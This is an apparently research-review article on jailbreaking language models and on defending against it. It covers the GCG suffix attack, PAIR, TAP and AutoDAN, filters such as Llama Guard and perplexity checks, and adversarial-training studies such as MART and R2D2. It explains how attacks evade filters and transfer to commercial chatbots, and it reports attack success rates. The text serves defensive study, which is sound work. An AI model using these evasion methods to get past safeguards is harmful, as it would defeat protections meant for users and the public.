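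The GPT-4 documents, published less than two weeks after the article, do not confirm it. OpenAI lists "model-generated synthetic prompts" among the sources of training prompts but does not call them attacks. It reports on its GPT-4 web page that the model helped create training data for safety work, again without mentioning attacks. OpenAI mentions research on red-teaming language models with other language models in the system card, but as something that "some have explored".

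The GPT-4 system card describes an automated loop for reducing false statements but has no similar account of one for jailbreaks. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the errors in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked it again, repeating this up to five times if errors remained. OpenAI then used the original and corrected answers as training data.

That absence is weak evidence, because OpenAI said in the technical report that it would give no further details of its training method, citing competition and safety. The documents also concern GPT-4, whereas ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 when Heaven conducted his interviews. His report is credible because he had direct access to the people responsible, but it shows at most that OpenAI was using model-written attacks in some form by early 2023.

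### Assurances without a method

Other statements from the period were less detailed. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it said it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests and was using a separate moderation system to warn about or block some unsafe content. It expected the moderation system to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

Anthropic's *Claude 2* announcement described the model as harder to prompt into producing offensive or dangerous output. On an internal test with a large set of harmful prompts, Claude 2 was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. An automated system scored the test, and staff regularly checked the results by hand. The announcement does not mention attacks generated during training, and a score on a fixed set of prompts does not show how the model would respond to an attacker who keeps trying. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's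 president, acknowledged in an interview with Fast Company Middle East that someone who attacked Claude all day could probably jailbreak it.

The researchers behind GCG had shared early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and its publication on 27 July 2023 gave the companies an obvious occasion to mention adversarial training if they were using it. Metz (2023) collected responses for the New York Times in *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots*. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that there was more work to do. Hannah Wong of OpenAI said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust against adversarial attacks. Elijah Lawal of Google said the company had built important guardrails into its chatbot Bard and would continue to improve them.

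The companies said a little more the following week in WIRED's *A New Attack Impacts Major AI Chatbots*. Wong told WIRED that OpenAI's work included ways to spot unusual patterns of activity, continuous red-teaming to simulate threats, and a "general and agile way to fix model weaknesses" that new attacks reveal. The first is monitoring, and the last sounds like patching after someone discovers an attack. Red-teaming could supply attacks for training, but Wong did not say whether people or programs did it, or whether OpenAI trained on the results.

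Sellitto told WIRED that Anthropic was "experimenting with ways to strengthen base model guardrails" and investigating further layers of defence. Strengthening the model itself could well involve adversarial training, but "experimenting" suggests that this work was still research and not an established part of Claude's training.

In Google's statement, Lawal described the guardrails in Bard as "like the ones posited by this research", a phrase too vague to count as more than a general assurance. He could have meant adversarial training, which Zou and colleagues discussed as a possible defence, but they also discussed content filters and changes to pretraining, and he did not say which he had in mind.

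All three companies blocked the attacks described in the paper. Zico Kolter, one of its authors, then sent WIRED new strings that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said his group had thousands of them. Whatever measures OpenAI and Google had taken by then did not make the two chatbots robust to new attacks of this type.

### Claude 2's low attack success rate

Claude 2 complied with only 2.1% of the harmful requests in the GCG transfer tests, far fewer than any other commercial model. Undisclosed adversarial training at Anthropic would explain this, but several other things might too.

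Anthropic is unlikely to have trained Claude 2 against GCG itself. Metz reports that the researchers disclosed their methods to the company in the week of publication, when Claude 2 was already in public use. To train against a similar attack, Anthropic would have needed to develop one on its own, since the text searches that others had published by then were weak, as Carlini and colleagues found in June. Anthropic could instead have trained on attacks written by a language model, but it is uncertain whether that would protect against gibberish suffixes.

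Zou and colleagues suggest that the choice of source models could explain part of the result, since Vicuna's link to ChatGPT may have made the attack better suited to OpenAI's models than to Anthropic's. The source models also mattered for Claude Instant 1, an earlier Anthropic model, which looked highly resistant to suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone but not to the one optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco together. In a separate comparison, suffixes optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs did better on average across a set of closed models than suffixes from other sources, but that average does not show how well they would have worked on Claude 2.

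The suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco worked on more than a third of requests to Claude Instant 1 but hardly ever on Claude 2, a gap that the choice of source models does not easily explain. The comparison involves very few suffixes, so luck could have played a part, but Claude 2 probably did differ in some relevant way. It was newer and more capable, and Anthropic had worked further on its safety. Any of these differences could have contributed.

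The paper's second explanation is a content filter that seemed to check users' text before it reached Claude. This is less convincing for the 2.1% figure, because the tests probably bypassed the filter. Zou and colleagues observed it in the chat interface but not in the API, the channel through which software sends requests to the model. In the tests they set Claude's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, and users can normally do that through an API but not in a chat window. The filter may still have stopped attacks typed into the chat window. They also doubted that such filters help for long, because in computer vision attackers had always managed to defeat the detector and the model together.

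Ordinary safety training may have been enough to produce some resistance to automated attacks. Llama 2 Chat is a useful comparison because Meta described how it trained the model, and it relied on manual red-teaming. Mazeika and colleagues report that Llama 2 Chat models were the most robust to GCG before their own work in 2024. When Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each request, GCG succeeded far less often on Llama 2 Chat than on Vicuna. Training on human-written attacks can therefore coincide with noticeably better resistance to an automatic one. Llama 2 Chat was still not strongly robust, since a single shared suffix worked on most new requests.

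No public test attacked Claude 2 using its own gradients. Such attacks are usually stronger than those built on another model, as Mądry and colleagues found with image classifiers. The 2.1% figure comes from the weaker type, so a vulnerable model could have produced it if its vulnerabilities differed from Vicuna's.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these explanations. Let A stand for undisclosed adversarial training and R for the low success rate. Then

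$$\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(\text{not }A\mid R)} \;=\; \frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(R\mid \text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}$$

Claude 2's low attack success rate is weak evidence that it was adversarially trained by any method, because a low rate has other possible explanations and so would not be very unlikely without such training. Suppose, for illustration, that a low rate has a 90% chance with adversarial training and a 30% chance without it. The odds of adversarial training would then triple, so someone who had put its probability at 10% should raise it to 25%. The result is even weaker evidence of training against gradient-based attacks, because training on attacks written by people or by another model could also produce a low rate.

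Anthropic could have tested whether Claude 2 resisted GCG by running the attack on the model's weights. If the search had quickly found working suffixes, the low transfer rate would have reflected the attacker's lack of access. If it had failed even with many more steps, Claude 2 would have had real resistance to GCG, though identifying the cause would still have required its training records. Outsiders could only try the indirect test that Zou and colleagues proposed, using an imitation of Claude.

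### What the silence can establish

A company that had run gradient-based attacks during training would have had reasons not to announce it. OpenAI had already said it was withholding its training method for competitive and safety reasons. Naming the attack used in training might also help someone design an adaptive one, for example by searching for longer suffixes than the model had been trained against. A small experiment that failed, or that made the model refuse too much, might never have appeared in any document about the finished product.

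Some evidence suggests that no provider had done large-scale adversarial training against automatically generated jailbreaks by mid-2023. GCG became public only at the end of July 2023, and no provider is known to have had an equally effective text attack before then. Sellitto's statement indicated that Anthropic's work on jailbreaks was at the research stage. New strings from Kolter's group still worked on ChatGPT and Bard after OpenAI and Google knew about the attack. Adversarial training can fail, so this result does not rule out that either company had tried it.

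OpenAI described GPT-4's safety training at some length, including several automated steps, none of which was a gradient-based attack. Meta described a process that began with collected prompts, and outside researchers understood the red-teaming to be manual. Anthropic's announcement and press statements give much less detail about training. For Google, the only evidence is Lawal's brief remarks about Bard, which don't establish what the company had disclosed in its technical publications, let alone what it had tried in private.

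## Patching known jailbreaks: its cost and its reach

By early August 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had blocked the suffixes published with GCG, but Zico Kolter's group had thousands more. The researchers had warned the companies in advance, which gave them time to block the exact attacks in the paper but not adversarial attacks in general, according to Fast Company's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered ‘unlimited’ ways to jailbreak ChatGPT*. On the website for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter and his co-authors wrote that they expected some of the published strings to stop working but doubted that providers could ever fully patch the underlying weakness.

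Blocking a string is the simplest form of patching. A provider can also filter or rewrite what users send, or retrain a model on examples of the new attack. These methods differ in how much work each new attack requires, how much they add to the cost of each request, and which attacks they miss.

### Blocking exact strings

A provider can block a known GCG suffix with a regular expression, a pattern that software looks for in each message. Writing the pattern takes little work, and checking a message against it takes almost no computation. Harmless users are unaffected because they don't type these suffixes by accident.

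A pattern that blocks one known suffix misses every other suffix. In his December talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said he thought the companies had only added a regular expression for the string that appeared in press coverage. Earlier in the talk, he tried a suffix live on GPT-3.5, and it worked the first time, although he had expected it to fail about half the time. Finding a new suffix for a single request takes about 20 minutes on one A100, which costs less than a dollar at $2 an hour. Suffixes that transfer to commercial chatbots take longer to find, but the attacker can reuse them on many requests.

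### Filtering and rewriting inputs

GCG's suffixes have something in common that a filter can look for, which is that they are mostly gibberish. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) \;=\; \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1\cdots x_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent sentences have low perplexity, while random strings of tokens have very high perplexity.

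Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejects any prompt above a certain perplexity. They set the limit at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so the filter let all of those requests through and rejected only more unusual text. A second version checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens, because fluent text around a short stretch of gibberish can keep the prompt's average perplexity below the limit. On five open models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the first version missed at most 1% of the GCG prompts and the second missed none.

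Both versions also flagged harmless prompts. The whole-prompt filter flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 9%. The rates ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues considered rejecting one harmless prompt in ten untenable. They suggested passing flagged prompts to a second defence or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

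The perplexity filter needs no update for each new gibberish suffix, and it adds little computing because the chatbot already calculates most of what the filter needs while reading the prompt. An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that has both low perplexity and a low GCG loss. When Jain and colleagues tried this, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one, and the prompts were much worse at jailbreaking the model. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker, giving a 52% success rate on the unfiltered model and getting 32% of the prompts past the windowed filter.

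A perplexity filter is little use against attacks written in ordinary sentences, including most human-written jailbreaks and those PAIR generates. Paraphrasing can in principle disrupt these too, but Jain and colleagues tested it only on GCG. They had ChatGPT reword each prompt before passing it to the target model, which usually removed GCG's suffix and kept the request. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

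| Model | Request alone | With GCG suffix | With suffix, after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing therefore removed nearly all the attack's effect, but it could not make a model refuse requests it would have answered without the attack. Alpaca's rate fell slightly below its starting point because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request.

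Paraphrasing harmless instructions before the chatbot saw them lowered scores on a standard test of answer quality by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. This may be partly because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, so that Vicuna received the answer and thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing also delays the chatbot's reply, because a second model must first write a new prompt. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can target it directly. Jain and colleagues used GCG to make Llama 2 Chat repeat a ten-token adversarial string word for word when told to paraphrase.

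Another kind of filter is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta released one, Llama Guard, in December 2023. Kolter reported that his group ran GCG on it the day it was released and found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe. Meta had not claimed that Llama Guard would resist such attacks.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured the tokens and time that several defences add to each request. Llama Guard processed about 636 extra tokens and took 0.8 seconds. Aligner, which rewrites the chatbot's answers, used about 2,279 tokens and took 30 seconds, probably partly because its implementation was inefficient. A chatbot fine-tuned to resist attacks used no extra tokens.

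Llama Guard's protection was also uneven. On Llama 3 8B, it stopped every otherwise successful attack from a method that uses the model's token probabilities to search for jailbreaks, but none from PAIR. A filter that reads the chatbot's internal activations did better, stopping at least 96% of otherwise successful attacks for eleven of the thirteen methods. For the remaining two, which used other languages or a conversation of several turns, it stopped fewer than half.

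Filters can also be unpopular with a product's operators. Kolter said that about two months before his talk, his group's attacks had stopped working on ChatGPT, which would start to answer, then stop and refuse. He guessed that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because it interfered with normal use, though he could not confirm this. He considered the decision whether to defend a chatbot against these attacks an economic one.

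### Retraining on a few examples

A provider can retrain the chatbot itself on a new jailbreak, as OpenAI said it was doing in early 2023. This adds nothing to the cost of each request, and the training can take less than an hour, as it did for Kim and colleagues. But changing the chatbot's weights can affect its answers to other requests, so the provider has to test it again. Training on examples of one kind of attack may do little to protect against another. For example, mixing human-written attacks into the fine-tuning data did not protect Jain and colleagues' model against GCG.

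Retraining a separate filter leaves the chatbot unchanged. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter could adapt after seeing only a few examples of a new jailbreak. The six families of attack included PAIR, gradually escalating conversations, and requests written in a cipher. They targeted GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each with Llama Guard 2 screening its inputs.

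The experiment simulated a provider discovering a new jailbreak after release. Peng and colleagues took between one and 25 successful attacks from each family. A 70-billion-parameter model summarised the trick behind an example and applied it to other harmful requests, producing about 1,000 variants per family. The researchers then compared five ways of using the examples and variants. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 on them, together with an equal number of harmless prompts, worked best. Afterwards, they adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

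With one example from each attack family, the fine-tuned filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on modified versions it had not seen. Regular expressions written by a language model cut the rate more than 15-fold on attacks of the same kind, but were much less effective on the modified versions.

The generated variants accounted for much of the improvement. Averaged over both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3% of the time with 1,000 variants per family. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less.

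Using the 70-billion-parameter model to write jailbreak variants takes far less computing than producing training data with GCG. Suppose the model reads and writes a total of 1,000 tokens per variant. A thousand variants then take as much computing as running 10 million tokens through a 7-billion-parameter model, whereas a single 500-step GCG attack on a model of that size processes about 26 million. On similar assumptions, the full update for all six families, including the fine-tuning, would take about as much computing as four GCG attacks. The actual amount would be somewhat higher, because models write text less efficiently than they read it and some jailbreaks are very long.

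The 15-fold figure matters more to a provider, since attackers change their methods once a patch stops them. But it was measured on attacks fairly similar to the known ones. In the cipher family, for example, the filter was trained on a Caesar cipher and numeric character codes, then tested on Morse code. Peng and colleagues trained on all six families together, so they did not measure protection against any other family, and GCG was not among the six. Nobody attacked the retrained filter with knowledge of how it worked, and the researchers acknowledge that an adaptive attack might exploit weaknesses in it.

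Fine-tuning the filter hardly increased its refusal rate on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, so the refusal rate may increase more on other kinds of harmless prompts.

Other work suggests that filters do badly on jailbreak families absent from their training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, found that Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 unsafe requests written in plain language. They then disguised the same requests in three ways that its training had not covered. The filter caught 50% of those in a role-playing template, 20% of those embedded in code and 12% of those in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

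### Noticing the attack

A provider cannot retrain on an attack it does not know about, and an attacker who finds a useful jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards from the chatbot's reply, and in their experiment a language model did this. In practice, a provider might learn of an attack from its monitoring, from researchers, or from a bug bounty programme that pays people to report attacks.

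Peng and colleagues note that rapid response is best suited to harms that build up over many conversations, because the provider can then act before most of the damage occurs. It may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm. Its effectiveness also depends heavily on whether attackers first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, where the provider may spot it, or save it for a dangerous request.

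Yang and colleagues tried to detect new jailbreaks automatically. They built a small filter from GPT-2 that compares each prompt with its training data, flags unfamiliar ones and retrains on them. It flagged 95.5% of the new jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two training updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. This works for attacks that look strange, such as encoded text, but a harmful request in ordinary language may not look unfamiliar.

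The most detailed report from a working product is *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Several of its authors work or interned at Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a chatbot filter, and the figures are the company's own. Its staff used to collect and label examples of each new threat, then retrain the filter, which took 40 to 90 hours. They could handle three or four threats a month.

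The new system starts with at least 30 examples and a description of the attack. Language models use these to write about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless. For a jailbreak that rewrites requests in classical Chinese, the harmless half is also in classical Chinese, so that the filter does not learn to block the style. The system then automatically checks the samples, favours those that the current filter gets wrong, and retrains the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over, roughly twice the old rate.

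Sangfor's security team still looks for new jailbreak techniques manually, in customer reports, internal tests, research papers and online forums, because automatic detection was unreliable for such varied attacks. The 16 to 24 hours for patching begin only when the team has confirmed a threat. If an attack goes unnoticed for 30 days and a manual patch takes another 10, attackers have 40 days to use it. A one-day patch would still leave them 31 days.

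*DARWIN* and *GuardrailAgent*, two other filters from 2026, are also designed to keep learning. *GuardrailAgent* reports an F1 score of 95.8% on a collection of more than ten types of attack. F1 combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Someone had already published or built every attack in the collection, so the score does not directly measure how the filter would handle a secret one.

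### Patching and adversarial training compared

The table compares these forms of patching with adversarial training that uses GCG as its inner attack. The computing figure comes from the earlier example of 4,000 attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Blocking strings | Perplexity filter or paraphrasing | Retraining a filter | Adversarial training with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front computing | Almost none | Almost none | One training run on a small model | About 1,330 A100-hours |
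| Cost per new attack | One new pattern | None if the method already stops it; otherwise a new method | About a day, with two hours of staff time, at Sangfor | None if the training covers it; otherwise more training |
| Running cost | Almost none | Little for perplexity, an extra model call for paraphrasing; some harmless prompts suffer | An extra model call; some false alarms | None |
| Exposure before the patch | Until someone notices and blocks the string | None for gibberish; indefinite for attacks it misses | Until someone notices, plus the update time | None for attacks the training covers |
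| Coverage of unseen attacks | None | Attacks with the same surface features | Good on close variants, often poor on new families | Aims at everything the inner attack could find; anything beyond is uncertain |

Patching can cost a provider less than adversarial training because it deals only with attacks that people actually use. Adversarial training with GCG uses about 85,000 times as much computing to find each attack as to learn from it, and many of those attacks might never have occurred to anyone. Patching can also address tricks that GCG would not produce, such as role-play or a slowly escalating conversation. Xu and colleagues point out that each model needs its own fine-tuning, whereas one filter can protect several models. A provider can keep the same filter when it replaces the chatbot, and can withdraw a patch that causes trouble.

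Adversarial training lets the provider look for attacks before release, so nobody has to suffer or report one first. This matters most for attacks that are kept private and for requests where even one harmful answer is unacceptable. GCG also makes it easy for attackers to generate new suffixes, so a provider that patches them individually will always be behind. Resistance trained into the weights also remains when a user downloads an open model and runs it without the developer's filter. This protection is still limited because, as Jain and colleagues observe, someone who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

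A provider can also run the adversarial loop on a separate filter instead of the chatbot. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a filter on attacks from a generator that keeps evolving. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks, but that figure does not measure how many harmless inputs it blocked. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also separate filters trained on generated examples. The provider does not have to wait for a real attack and trains a smaller model in each round, but the filter has to check every user request.

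## The first training experiments, September 2023 to February 2024

Zou and colleagues had asked whether repeated rounds of attack and training would produce a model that resists GCG. Researchers came closer to an answer over the next seven months. Jain and colleagues first trained on a fixed set of human-written attacks, then a team at Meta had a language model write new attacks in every round, and finally Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG itself during training.

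### A substitute for adversarial training

Jain and colleagues published their test in September 2023. They used harmful prompts from Ganguli and colleagues' collection instead of GCG attacks, which they considered too slow to generate. They mixed the harmful prompts into the instruction data for Alpaca, which consists mostly of harmless instructions with good answers. About a fifth of the training examples were harmful prompts, each paired with a standard refusal.

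They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the mixture for three passes through the data, and separately trained a finished Alpaca model on it for 500 more steps. Answer quality in the table is the percentage of answers that an automatic judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Training | Answer quality | Request alone | With GCG suffix |
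|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, instruction data only | 48.5 | 95 | 96 |
| LLaMA, harmful prompts mixed in | 45.0 | 94 | 96 |
| Alpaca, 500 further steps on the mixture | 47.4 | 89 | 95 |

The trained models complied with about nine in ten harmful requests even without an attack, so the 95% and 96% success rates do not clearly show that adversarial training failed. The models had hardly learned to refuse, which left the suffix few refusals to overcome. They may have complied because the test requests were phrased as instructions, much like those the rest of the training data taught them to follow. The scoring may also have inflated the rates, since it counted any reply without a phrase from a fixed list of refusals as a success.

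The experiment also left out the inner problem of the min-max formula, which is to search for attacks on the current model. The training prompts were written by people attacking Anthropic's models in 2022, and they stayed the same as LLaMA's weights changed. They were also readable, whereas the test attack used nearly meaningless 20-token suffixes. In effect, Jain and colleagues tested whether training on old human-written jailbreaks protects against a new automatic attack.

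The training did not help, even though the test attack was weaker than it could have been. Jain and colleagues had optimised the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco rather than on the models they had just trained, and searching directly on the trained models would probably have worked at least as well. Their result leaves open whether training against GCG would help, and they listed finding a good approximation to that method among the open questions.

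They stopped there because of the computing required. Fine-tuning Alpaca took about half a day on four workstation graphics cards, or 48 card-hours. Mazeika and colleagues later measured 20 minutes per GCG attack on an A100, a faster card. At that rate, 48 card-hours would have produced only 144 attacks.

Jain and colleagues also tried a harsher form of training, which pushed the model towards a refusal for each harmful prompt and away from the inappropriate reply recorded in the collection. When harmful prompts made up 20% of the data, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they reduced the share to 10% and then 5%, it repeated a single token in response to almost every prompt. They gave no robustness figures for this version because it was practically unusable.

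The training objective may have contributed to this collapse. Training away from a reply y to a prompt x means minimising log p(y | x), which falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making an already unlikely reply even less likely, and nothing in that term prevents this from damaging the rest of the model's language.

### Attacks written by a second model

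In *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) at Meta addressed one weakness of the September test by updating the attacks as the model changed. They trained an attacking model and a target model in alternation. Both models began as the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, fine-tuned on fewer than 4,000 ordinary instructions and answers. People supplied about 2,400 harmful prompts, about 1,700 for training and the rest for testing.

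Each round went as follows:

1. The attacker received prompts that had succeeded in the previous round and wrote similar ones.
2. The target answered the new prompts, and two reward models scored each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. If an answer scored low on safety, the attack counted as a success. The attacker then trained on the pair of prompts, learning to turn the old one into the new one.
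4. If an answer scored high on both safety and helpfulness, the target trained on it.

The helpfulness score discouraged the target from refusing everything. For example, a curt refusal to write an insulting tweet scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the target did not train on it. Another answer, which declined to help someone evade tax but suggested legal ways to pay less, scored well on both.

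This selection rule also had a drawback, because successful attacks produced unsafe answers that were unsuitable as training data. In a typical round, the target trained on attacks it had just resisted and learned from successful ones only indirectly, when the attacker later wrote similar prompts. Ge and colleagues partly avoided this in the first round by putting a safety instruction before each prompt and keeping the better answers that resulted. Near the end, they sampled several answers to each prompt, so that an attack that had succeeded once could still yield a safe answer.

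On the human-written test prompts, the share of answers that the safety reward model judged unsafe fell from 31.4% before the first round to 15.4%, 10.1%, 5.9% and 4.8% after successive rounds. Human annotators found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. They judged 5.7% of ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts unsafe, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4 and 4.2% for Llama 2 Chat 70B. On a separate set of prompts from Anthropic, the share of the trained model's answers that annotators judged unsafe fell from 12.1% to 4.9%.

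The human annotators' figures are more reliable than the reward model's because the reward model also selected the training data. On the team's own test prompts, the reward model flagged more answers than the annotators did before training and fewer afterwards. On the Anthropic prompts, it still flagged more after training, 6.9% compared with the annotators' 4.9%, but the gap had shrunk from about 15 percentage points to two. Both changes would be expected if the target model had learned to score well on the reward model as well as to be safer.

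Ge and colleagues reached this level with far less human writing than Meta had used for Llama 2 Chat, whose red-teaming involved more than 350 people over several months. Between the first and last rounds, helpfulness scores fell by only 3% to 4% on the team's own harmless questions and hardly changed on a public test. The questions were about ordinary subjects such as education and lifestyle, so the scores do not measure how often the model refused harmless requests that sound harmful.

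The attacker succeeded with about 30% of its prompts in the first round, 32% in the second, 20% in the third and 10% in the fourth. The team stopped there because it had too few suitable examples for another round. The decline could mean that the target had become robust or that the attacker was no longer producing new kinds of attack. Ge and colleagues expected that further progress would need human red-teamers or other attacks such as GCG.

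Ge and colleagues had already tried GCG suffixes as a source of training attacks. In the first round these drew more harmful answers than any other method, but they lost much of their effect once the target had trained on them. Training on them also improved the target's results on the human-written test prompts only modestly. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model can easily recognise a suffix because it always comes at the end of the request and reads strangely.

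This was still a weak test of GCG as an inner attack. The team notes that GCG would need modification to attack a model that keeps changing, which suggests that it optimised its suffixes in advance. The main tests all used readable prompts, so they do not measure how well a MART-trained model would withstand a new GCG search. Ge and colleagues proposed extending their method to multi-turn conversations. *MTSA* (2025) later did so and included MART among the methods it compared.

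### GCG inside the training loop

In February 2024, Mazeika and colleagues published Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method that continued the GCG search as the model trained. They chose GCG because it was the most effective attack they had found against robust models such as Llama 2. To limit the computation, they kept a pool of 180 unfinished attacks, each consisting of a harmful request, its current suffix and the opening of the response that the suffix was meant to elicit.

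Training repeated these steps:

1. Draw eight attacks at random from the pool.
2. Improve each suffix with five GCG steps against the current model, starting from where the last search left off.
3. Compute the losses on these attacks and on ordinary instruction data, then update the model's weights once.
4. After every 50 updates, restart a random 20% of the pool from scratch.

The run consisted of 500 updates. Let x be a request, s its suffix, t the harmful opening and r a fixed refusal. The loss for each update was the sum of three parts:

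$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x\oplus s)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x\oplus s)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p_\theta(v \mid u)$$

The toward loss trains the model to refuse the attacked request. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss trains it to give a good answer v to an ordinary instruction u. Together they match the chatbot version of the min-max formula, with equal weight on refusal and helpfulness.

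The added away loss trains the model to lower the probability of the opening t, which GCG is designed to raise. This removes part of the mismatch between GCG's objective and the trainer's, although the toward loss still concerns a different piece of text.

Jain and colleagues had also trained a model away from harmful text, but their objective had no lower limit. R2D2's away loss approaches zero as the opening becomes unlikely. The difference is clearest in how strongly each objective pushes down log p. For Jain and colleagues the strength is always 1, whereas for the away loss it is

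$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}}{\partial \log p} \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This value is 1 if GCG has raised the probability of the opening to 50%, but only about 0.01 if the probability is 1%, so training then barely changes the model further. Mazeika and colleagues do not give this as the reason for their choice, but it may help explain why their model remained usable. They also trained the model away from a short opening rather than a whole harmful reply.

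Keeping old attacks saves work because a suffix that worked on a recent version of the model is often close to one that works on the current version. Five more steps may be enough, while a new search might take hundreds. Mazeika and colleagues took the idea from work by Shafahi and colleagues and others on faster adversarial training for images.

The compute saving depends on the model changing slowly. With eight suffixes drawn from a pool of 180 at each update, a suffix is drawn again after about 22 updates on average, and the model may have learned to resist it by then. Restarting part of the pool adds variety, so that the model does not just memorise 180 suffixes, but it also discards unfinished searches. Over the whole run, the settings imply an average of about 40 GCG steps per suffix, compared with 500 in the original attack.

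The run, including the ordinary training, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 A100-hours. This is about a tenth of the earlier estimate for generating 4,000 new attacks. At $2 per A100-hour, the run would cost about $256, so even a university group could afford adversarial training against GCG for a small model by early 2024.

### What R2D2 resisted

Mazeika and colleagues started from the base version of Mistral 7B and used the training code of Zephyr, an open chatbot built on the same model. They compared the resulting model with Zephyr and other models on 400 harmful text requests. A separate language model judged whether each reply carried out the request, and its judgments agreed with human labels 93% of the time. This test is stricter than Jain and colleagues' list of refusal phrases, so the success rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

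The headline result was a GCG success rate of 5.9% on R2D2, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% on the 13B version. The detailed results differ slightly, and the table shows some of them as attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Zephyr | Zephyr with R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| GCG, separate search for each request | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
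| GCG, suffixes from other models | 61.1 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| Human-written jailbreak templates | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Persuasive rewording | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and evolves them automatically. In the stochastic few-shot attack, a language model writes new prompts modelled on its most promising earlier ones. TAP resembles PAIR but explores several lines of attack in a branching search.

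The GCG results partly answer Zou and colleagues' first question. Repeated rounds of attack and training produced a model that largely resisted GCG, including separate searches on its own weights. Running the search for more steps did not overcome this resistance, because GCG could not reach a low loss on the trained model. GCG never succeeded on the 200 requests most like those in earlier tests.

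Comparing R2D2 only with Zephyr exaggerates how much training on attacks helped. Zephyr's developers had trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers, so it complied with about two-thirds of the requests even without an attack. R2D2 reduced that to 14.2%, but ordinary refusal training might have achieved much of this reduction. Llama 2 Chat is a better comparison because it already refused nearly all of the plain requests, yet GCG still succeeded against it about a third of the time.

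The R2D2 model also complied less often when a request had a GCG suffix than when it had none. The effect was strongest for 100 requests that came with a passage of background text. The model complied with 48% of these without an attack, 21% when GCG searched for a suffix on the model itself, and none when the suffix came from other models. It may have learned to treat a gibberish suffix as a reason to refuse, as Ge and colleagues' explanation suggests. If so, some of its resistance to GCG came from recognising the attack rather than the harmful request.

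R2D2 resisted every attack better than Zephyr did, but the gains were uneven. TAP's success rate fell only from 66.5% to 60.8%, and PAIR's from 58.8% to 48.0%. Mazeika and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to how little the two attacks resemble GCG. The human-written templates are also readable but succeeded only 13.6% of the time, so readability alone cannot be the reason.

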